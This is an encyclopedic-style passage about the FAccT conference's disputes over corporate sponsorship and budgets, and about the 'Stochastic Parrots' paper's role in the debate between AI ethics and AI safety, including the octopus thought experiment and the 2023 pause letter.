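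Young and colleagues had a stronger case against the word "independent". The audit paper cited a definition by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others under which an external auditor has neither privileged access nor a formal tie to the maker of the system. Wilson's team had both, yet Pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues added that the company had used the paper's acceptance at FAccT in its marketing and lobbying. But their footnote dates the company post they cite for the marketing to May 2020, five months before papers for the conference were due, so the post can show that Pymetrics advertised the audit but not that it used FAccT's acceptance to do so. They also disclosed a social relationship with the founder of one of Pymetrics' competitors.

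They wanted a public register of research funding for the whole field, open debates on the main programme, and many more participants from activist groups, perhaps a majority. FAccT published their paper in its 2022 proceedings, which counts against their claim that the conference shuts out criticism. They had anticipated this objection, arguing that the conference makes industry-funded work and attacks on it look like parts of one consensus by publishing them together.

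There is still little evidence from computing. Gnewuch (2025), *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded AI papers are more insular in their citations and cite newer work than papers without such funding. This is consistent with the idea that money influences research, although companies may also choose to fund fast-moving subjects. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies of harm from conference sponsorship came mainly from medicine and public health. The case against FAccT's sponsors therefore still relies heavily on analogy with those fields.

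### The 2022 vote and budget

By 2022 the Steering Committee, a much larger body than the Executive Committee, voted on every new sponsor, and on a returning one if at least two members objected. It could reject a company only if more than half of its members took part and a majority voted against. If turnout was too low, the company became a sponsor unless the Executive Committee turned it down.

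The members rejected Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) but not DeepMind or Amazon, each of which gave $75,000. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) took this as a sign that members might reject only companies that had recently been in the news, even when others had much in common with them, as DeepMind most clearly did.

Their review also gives the budget for that year's conference.

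| 2022 budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Registration fees | $187,000 |
| Corporate sponsors | $260,000 |
| Foundations | $105,000 |
| One-off grant from the ACM | $223,000 |
| **Total income** | **$775,000** |
| Venue, streaming, online platform, event management, ACM fee | $336,500 |
| Travel support, accessibility grants, diversity scholars, community keynote | $270,000 |
| Catering | $130,000 |
| Invited speakers | $50,000 |
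| **Total expenses** | **$786,500** |

Companies provided 71% of the $365,000 in sponsorship, and sponsorship covered 46% of expenses. Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs at $386,500, nearly $200,000 more than registration fees brought in. But the items they call essential, listed in the first expense row, add up to $336,500. The $50,000 difference equals the cost of the invited speakers, whose fees they elsewhere class as inessential. By their own definition, the shortfall was about $150,000, and registration income would have had to rise by 80% to close it.

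The ACM's grant was large enough to fill that gap in 2022, but it was about to run out. The corporate money roughly matched what the conference spent on travel, accessibility, scholars and the community keynote. This is a problem for Young and colleagues, because that spending was the most likely to bring in the activists and poorer participants they wanted there. Without corporate sponsorship, FAccT would have had to find the money elsewhere or become a cheaper and probably more exclusive conference.

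### The 2023 review

The Executive Committee had asked Solon Barocas and Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar in Brussels and Nijmegen, to consider whether the conference should take money only from foundations. Barocas worked at Microsoft Research, and the review acknowledges this as a conflict of interest because Microsoft had given $5,000 in 2022.

They saw six risks, which they thought applied to foundations as well as companies. Sponsors may influence what researchers study and how they present their results. Sponsorship may improve a sponsor's reputation without good reason. Some people may stay away to avoid seeming to endorse a sponsor, or because they do not expect to feel welcome at an event it supports. Sponsors also get a head start in recruiting, and a conference that depends on their money will find it hard to refuse their demands.

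They nevertheless advised against relying on foundations alone. Many foundations are funded by fortunes made in the technology industry and invest in its companies. Small advocacy groups also depend on foundations, and a largely academic conference with other sources of money should perhaps not compete with them for that money. Public money was scarce, and a survey by Klaudia Jaźwińska of 25 leading computer science conferences found no government agency among the ten biggest sponsors.

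Barocas and Hildebrandt also likened sponsorship to a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. They would have preferred a real tax, with independent public bodies distributing the proceeds. The comparison is generous to the companies because sponsors, unlike taxpayers, get a logo on the website and can stop paying when they dislike the research.

The review proposed no detailed criteria for sponsors, although Funding Matters had asked for them five years earlier. Barocas and Hildebrandt knew of no conference that had managed to write any. They expected such criteria to exclude the wrong companies, miss others and cause legalistic quarrels, and feared that a sponsor which met them would claim FAccT's approval. They preferred to leave the first decision to the chairs, guided by the Strategic Plan, and to state publicly that accepting money implies no endorsement.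 But they also wrote that rejecting a sponsor signals disapproval. If so, a company that passes the vetting gains at least a little legitimacy despite the disclaimer.

The review was most specific about who should make the conference's decisions. Eighteen of the 72 Steering Committee members had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted no more than two members from any one organisation, and no more than one person from industry on the six-member Executive Committee. They also wanted no sponsor to provide more than 20% of the sponsorship money. Four sponsors had each given slightly more than that in 2022.

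### The present policy and later sponsors

FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, as it stood in August 2026, includes some of these ideas.

| Recommendation in 2023 | Sponsorship policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| State that accepting money is no endorsement | Included |
| Vote on any sponsor, new or returning, only after two objections | Included |
| Publish the budget online, with each sponsor's contribution | In part: chairs share the budget at the town hall and later on the conference's Slack |
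| Bar members from voting on their own employer, a funder or its competitors | Not included |
| Cap each sponsor at 20% of sponsorship money | Not included |
| Set quotas for industry and other sources | Not included |

The organisers adopted the measures that cost little but left out of the policy those that would have limited their income. Ending automatic votes on new sponsors makes it easier for a company to become a sponsor. But FAccT no longer supports events that sponsors hold to recruit staff or promote their brand, which partly addresses the complaint about parties. The cheapest listed sponsorship now costs $10,000.

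Both companies that the committee rejected in 2022 have since returned in some form. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025) thanks Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok for supporting that year's conference, along with Schmidt Sciences and the research centre Trustworthy Data Science & Security. Google merged DeepMind with one of its own research groups in 2023, so members could no longer treat the two as separate companies. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy whose support illustrates why Barocas and Hildebrandt doubted that foundation money is independent of the industry.

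At the 2025 town hall, a participant asked why the conference took money from military contractors, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe. The organisers replied that sponsors have no power over FAccT, according to an attendee's posts reproduced by Lightnews. As an example, they said they had refused a sponsor that offered to fund a best-paper award if it could choose the winner. If the posts are accurate, the rule against interference worked in that case, but the participant objected to taking the money at all.

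FAccT listed two sponsorship chairs for its 2026 conference in Montréal, Umang Bhatt of Cambridge and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos of the Technical University of Munich. Unlike Zevenbergen in 2021, neither worked for a sponsor, though Papakyriakopoulos had been at Sony AI three years earlier. People in this field often move between universities and companies, which limits what a rule about current employers can achieve. The 2026 programme included "Big AI's Regulatory Capture", a paper from the AI accountability research group AIAL about how the industry interferes with regulation and how governments let it.

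## The paper in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

While FAccT's members argued over sponsors, "stochastic parrot", a phrase from the title of the conference's best-known paper, became a slogan. People often use it to say that language models cannot do anything clever, which is a stronger claim than the paper made. Whether a model understands language, what it can do and what harm it causes are separate questions. Much of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety comes from using evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

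### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The argument behind the phrase comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist. They treat a language as a set of pairs, each linking a form, such as a sound or a string of letters, to what a speaker uses it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. A language model's training text contains only the forms. They concluded that a model trained to predict these forms cannot learn what they mean from any amount of text.

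They illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two people, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which words tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can still send the sort of praise B used to send, and A takes it for an opinion. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot give useful advice.

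In 2021, Bender and colleagues added an explanation of why readers find meaning in text generated by a language model. People make sense of words by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and purposes, even when they have never met the author, and they cannot easily stop when the text has no author. The paper prints GPT-3's answer to a question about who leads the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The model produced a military career for Dmitry Utkin, with dates, and a seat in parliament that he never held. Readers take the answer for a biography because biographies are normally written by somebody who means to inform. The paper therefore defines a language model as a system that stitches word sequences together by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

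Critics soon challenged the octopus test. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objected that an animal lonely enough to join a conversation must already have some concept of communication and a wish for it, which makes it a poor stand-in for a language model. The paper granted that a text-only model could not recognise a real bear, but held that it could in principle master language much as a person does. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) found that the octopus test has severe drawbacks similar to those of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. One obvious drawback is that the result depends on what A asks. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears because many people have written such advice, and on Bender and Koller's view the understanding still belongs to those people.

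Some readers also missed that the argument concerns what is possible in principle. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) describes researchers who cited the argument as if it had exposed a fault in current models, and then proposed a training technique to fix it. If Bender and Koller are right, no technique can help a model trained only on text.

### Evidence from newer models

The premise that models learn from form alone has become outdated fastest. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* noted that the argument supports no strong prediction about models that also learn from images or are adapted to produce something other than text. Bender and Koller had acknowledged that data containing more than form might teach a model some aspects of meaning. By 2026 leading models learned from images as well as text, from people's ratings of their answers, and from tasks that a computer can check, such as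 writing a program that passes its tests. Bender and Koller had argued that a model that saw only source code, and never what the code did, could not learn to run it, but developers now also train models on the results of running code.

Bender and colleagues had already answered this in part. In a footnote, they wrote that steering a model's output towards a style or topic does not give it an intention to communicate. They proposed asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. That is a good question, but it concerns institutions rather than understanding, since an expert who lies with impunity still understands the subject.

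Whether meaning needs a link to the outside world depends on one's theory of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A text-only model lacks meaning if meaning is reference, but its internal representations may carry some meaning if sense counts as well.

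*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds experimental evidence. Researchers can map language models' word embeddings onto vision models' picture embeddings accurately enough to find the right visual concept from text alone. Text therefore preserves much of the pattern of similarities and differences among things in the world. It doesn't follow that a model never trained on pictures can connect that pattern to the things themselves.

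"Stochastic Parrots" also said that a model's text rests on no "model of the world", and studies of models' inner workings count against this. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Othello is far simpler than the real world, but the model had learned to represent the board from form alone. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the model Claude, traced how Claude writes a rhyming couplet. They found that it represented possible rhymes before starting the second line, and when they suppressed its chosen word, it wrote a line that led to a different one. This does not fit well with the paper's description of models as joining words "haphazardly".

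The evidence on capability is clearer. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The result refutes the reading of "parrot" as a claim that models can only repeat what they have read. But a computer can check a formal proof without knowing what it is about, so the result is strong evidence about what models can do and weaker evidence about whether they grasp meaning.

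Bender has kept to her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had worked on Gebru's team at Google, call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that companies use AI hype to replace workers and public services with poor substitutes. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, transcription and chatbots, and she regards grouping them together as part of the marketing. This complaint was fair when separate programs did these jobs, and often still is, but it applies less to a single model that writes code, reads images and proves theorems.

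Bender and Mitchell both published updates on the paper in 2026. Mitchell's is titled "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". The title agrees with the 2021 paper in at least one respect, since the paper's definition covers language models and not AI in general. Salvaggio (2026) drew on Mitchell's update for a close reading of the original paper that October, and called the parrot an "increasingly contested analogy".

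None of this settles how much harm models do, since they can do harm whether or not they understand anything. Bender and colleagues recount the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation program rendered his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was wrong but fluent enough to hide the error. A better model would have translated the greeting correctly, but it could also write more convincing recruitment messages for extremists, a misuse that Bender and colleagues foresaw.

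### The 2023 pause letter

The dispute reached the newspapers with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered 31,810 signatures. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cites extensive research in support. "Stochastic Parrots" comes first in the alphabetical list of citations, but it supports only part of this claim. The paper describes serious risks, but it attributes them to systems that understand nothing, and it warns against believing that they do understand.

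Mitchell objected within days. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she found it unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The paper's four listed authors replied together on 31 March. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, says that the harms of "so-called AI" come from the acts of the people and companies deploying it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes them on those harms, which include worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that society did not have to adapt to a predetermined future, because the race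 to build larger models was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the authors as agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* took a middle position, accepting that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real risks, but not in the way the letter implied. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the letter also cited, told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

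Mitchell also said that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and Elon Musk signed the letter. But Communications of the ACM noted that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet did not. Two months later, Goudarzi (2023) reported, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The suspicion that talk of catastrophe suits the industry fits this May statement much better, because it made no specific demands of their companies, while the March letter would have delayed them by six months.

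### Diversion or preparation

Hanna and Bender argued against such talk in Scientific American. Wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care are already happening, and they called these harms the real threat of AI, rather than an imagined end of humanity. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, after weeks in which AI executives had warned of their own products' destructive potential. The following month Gebru made a related point about liability in an interview with 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, 2026), a Chinese news site. Its headline said that "loss of control" must not become an excuse that frees companies from responsibility. If a company can describe an accident as a loss of control, people may stop asking who decided to deploy the system. Duran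 (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, goes further and asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and power.

The claim that attention to catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms is partly testable. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but the experiments did not test for diversion of legislators' time or research money, where it would matter more.

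*The Dangers of Underclaiming* argues, on the other side, that researchers who play down what models can do in order to counter hype damage their own credibility when they warn about things like biased hiring software. They also leave people less prepared for the far larger effects that continued progress might bring. Progress did continue, and a reader who had learned from "Stochastic Parrots" that higher test scores might be a dead end had little reason to expect models that settle open conjectures. The argument shows that a low estimate of capability is a risky basis for ignoring the possibility of catastrophe, not that catastrophe is likely. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said he signed the pause letter because machines could now converse with people and pretend to be human, which was much the same worry that Bender and colleagues had raised two years earlier.

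Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the attack in an article in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope to remake humanity through technology. Rationalism here is a movement for better reasoning with a strong interest in AI. Effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar or hour, and longtermists give great weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres traced these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that they drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things people can. They also argued, on engineering grounds, that developers should build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can test a system for safety without first specifying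 what it is for.

Members of the movements objected mainly to being grouped together. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already likened the idea to a conspiracy theory in 2023, when the acronym was circulating online, and pointed to left-wing traditions of thinking about the future. Ozy Brennan, who writes from within effective altruism, complained in the magazine *Asterisk* that the idea lumps together groups with different beliefs. The objection has force on AI, because the grouping includes both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop it, and their shared ancestry is no guide to which of them is right. The engineering argument does not depend on that ancestry, and many in AI safety would accept it, since the pause letter itself called for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

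### Attempts to join the two fields

FAccT issued its own statement on AI policy in 2023, signed by the five members of the Executive Committee and more than 250 others. They said that their research had long anticipated harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and that policymakers already had tools to design, audit or resist such systems and should use them. The statement takes no position on extinction, and people from both camps signed it. They included Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for exposing bias in face recognition, as well as Roman Yampolskiy, David Krueger and Andrew Critch, who work on catastrophic risk. Gebru is the only listed "Stochastic Parrots" author who signed.

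Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, also signed. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, she cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose members agreed that both neglected present harms and uncertain future ones deserve urgent attention. That October the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice asked for three US policies to address both kinds of harm. In its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, the Future of Life Institute warned against concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, a concern close to the one the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had accused it of neglecting.

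Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics find it easier to sign letters together than to do research together. In late 2025 Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two, so the connection could weaken considerably if a few people changed jobs. The figures measure how separate the fields are rather than how hostile, since researchers in any two specialities tend to work with their own colleagues.

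### The dispute at the conference

In *What the FAccT?*, Alix Dunn, who had moderated the 2021 panels, described ideological battles "simmering in the background" at FAccT's 2024 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. They were between effective altruists, who in her view treat harm as an abstract numbers game, and researchers concerned with the lives of those affected. Spending a week in the same hotel also led to what was probably her longest conversation with somebody from AI safety, which she found very informative.

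The conference's members have not made the split a priority. For *Taking Stock at FAccT* (2026), Dudy, Simson and Long asked them what FAccT is and what it should become. Six people at a session in June 2025 wrote 33 opening statements, and others then voted and added their own on Polis, a website that shows where a group agrees. By August, 128 people had taken part, about 6.5% of the membership of FAccT's main Slack channel. The 59 usable statements fell into eleven themes, from visas and poster sessions to industry money, and none was AI safety. The questions invited comments about the conference more than about its subject, so this absence is weak evidence of indifference. A majority agreed that FAccT must remain a top venue for computing and social justice research, which suggests how they see its place among the fields. Participants were much less united on whether it should have practical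 effects beyond the conference.

Two sessions at the 2026 meeting in Montréal dealt directly with the dispute, according to FAccT's programme. One, "Envisioning AI Futures Without AGI", was about what research and policy would look like if nobody were pursuing machines smarter than people. Roel Dobbe, one of its organisers, raised the possibility that AGI is unsafe because the technical and economic structures around it are uncontrollable, whether or not a machine ever escapes human control. AI safety researchers could also study that possibility.

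The other session, "FAccT AI Solidarity Lexicon", was more combative. Its organisers argued that AI safety groups aligned with effective altruism had strategically spread terms such as "existential risk", "foundational models" and "hallucinations", and that these terms draw attention away from surveillance, discrimination and exploited labour. That account is doubtful for at least "foundation models", which a Stanford research centre popularised in 2021. The organisers also proposed to write a vocabulary for FAccT's researchers, who they said lacked a widely circulating one of their own, although "stochastic parrot" is a conspicuous exception.
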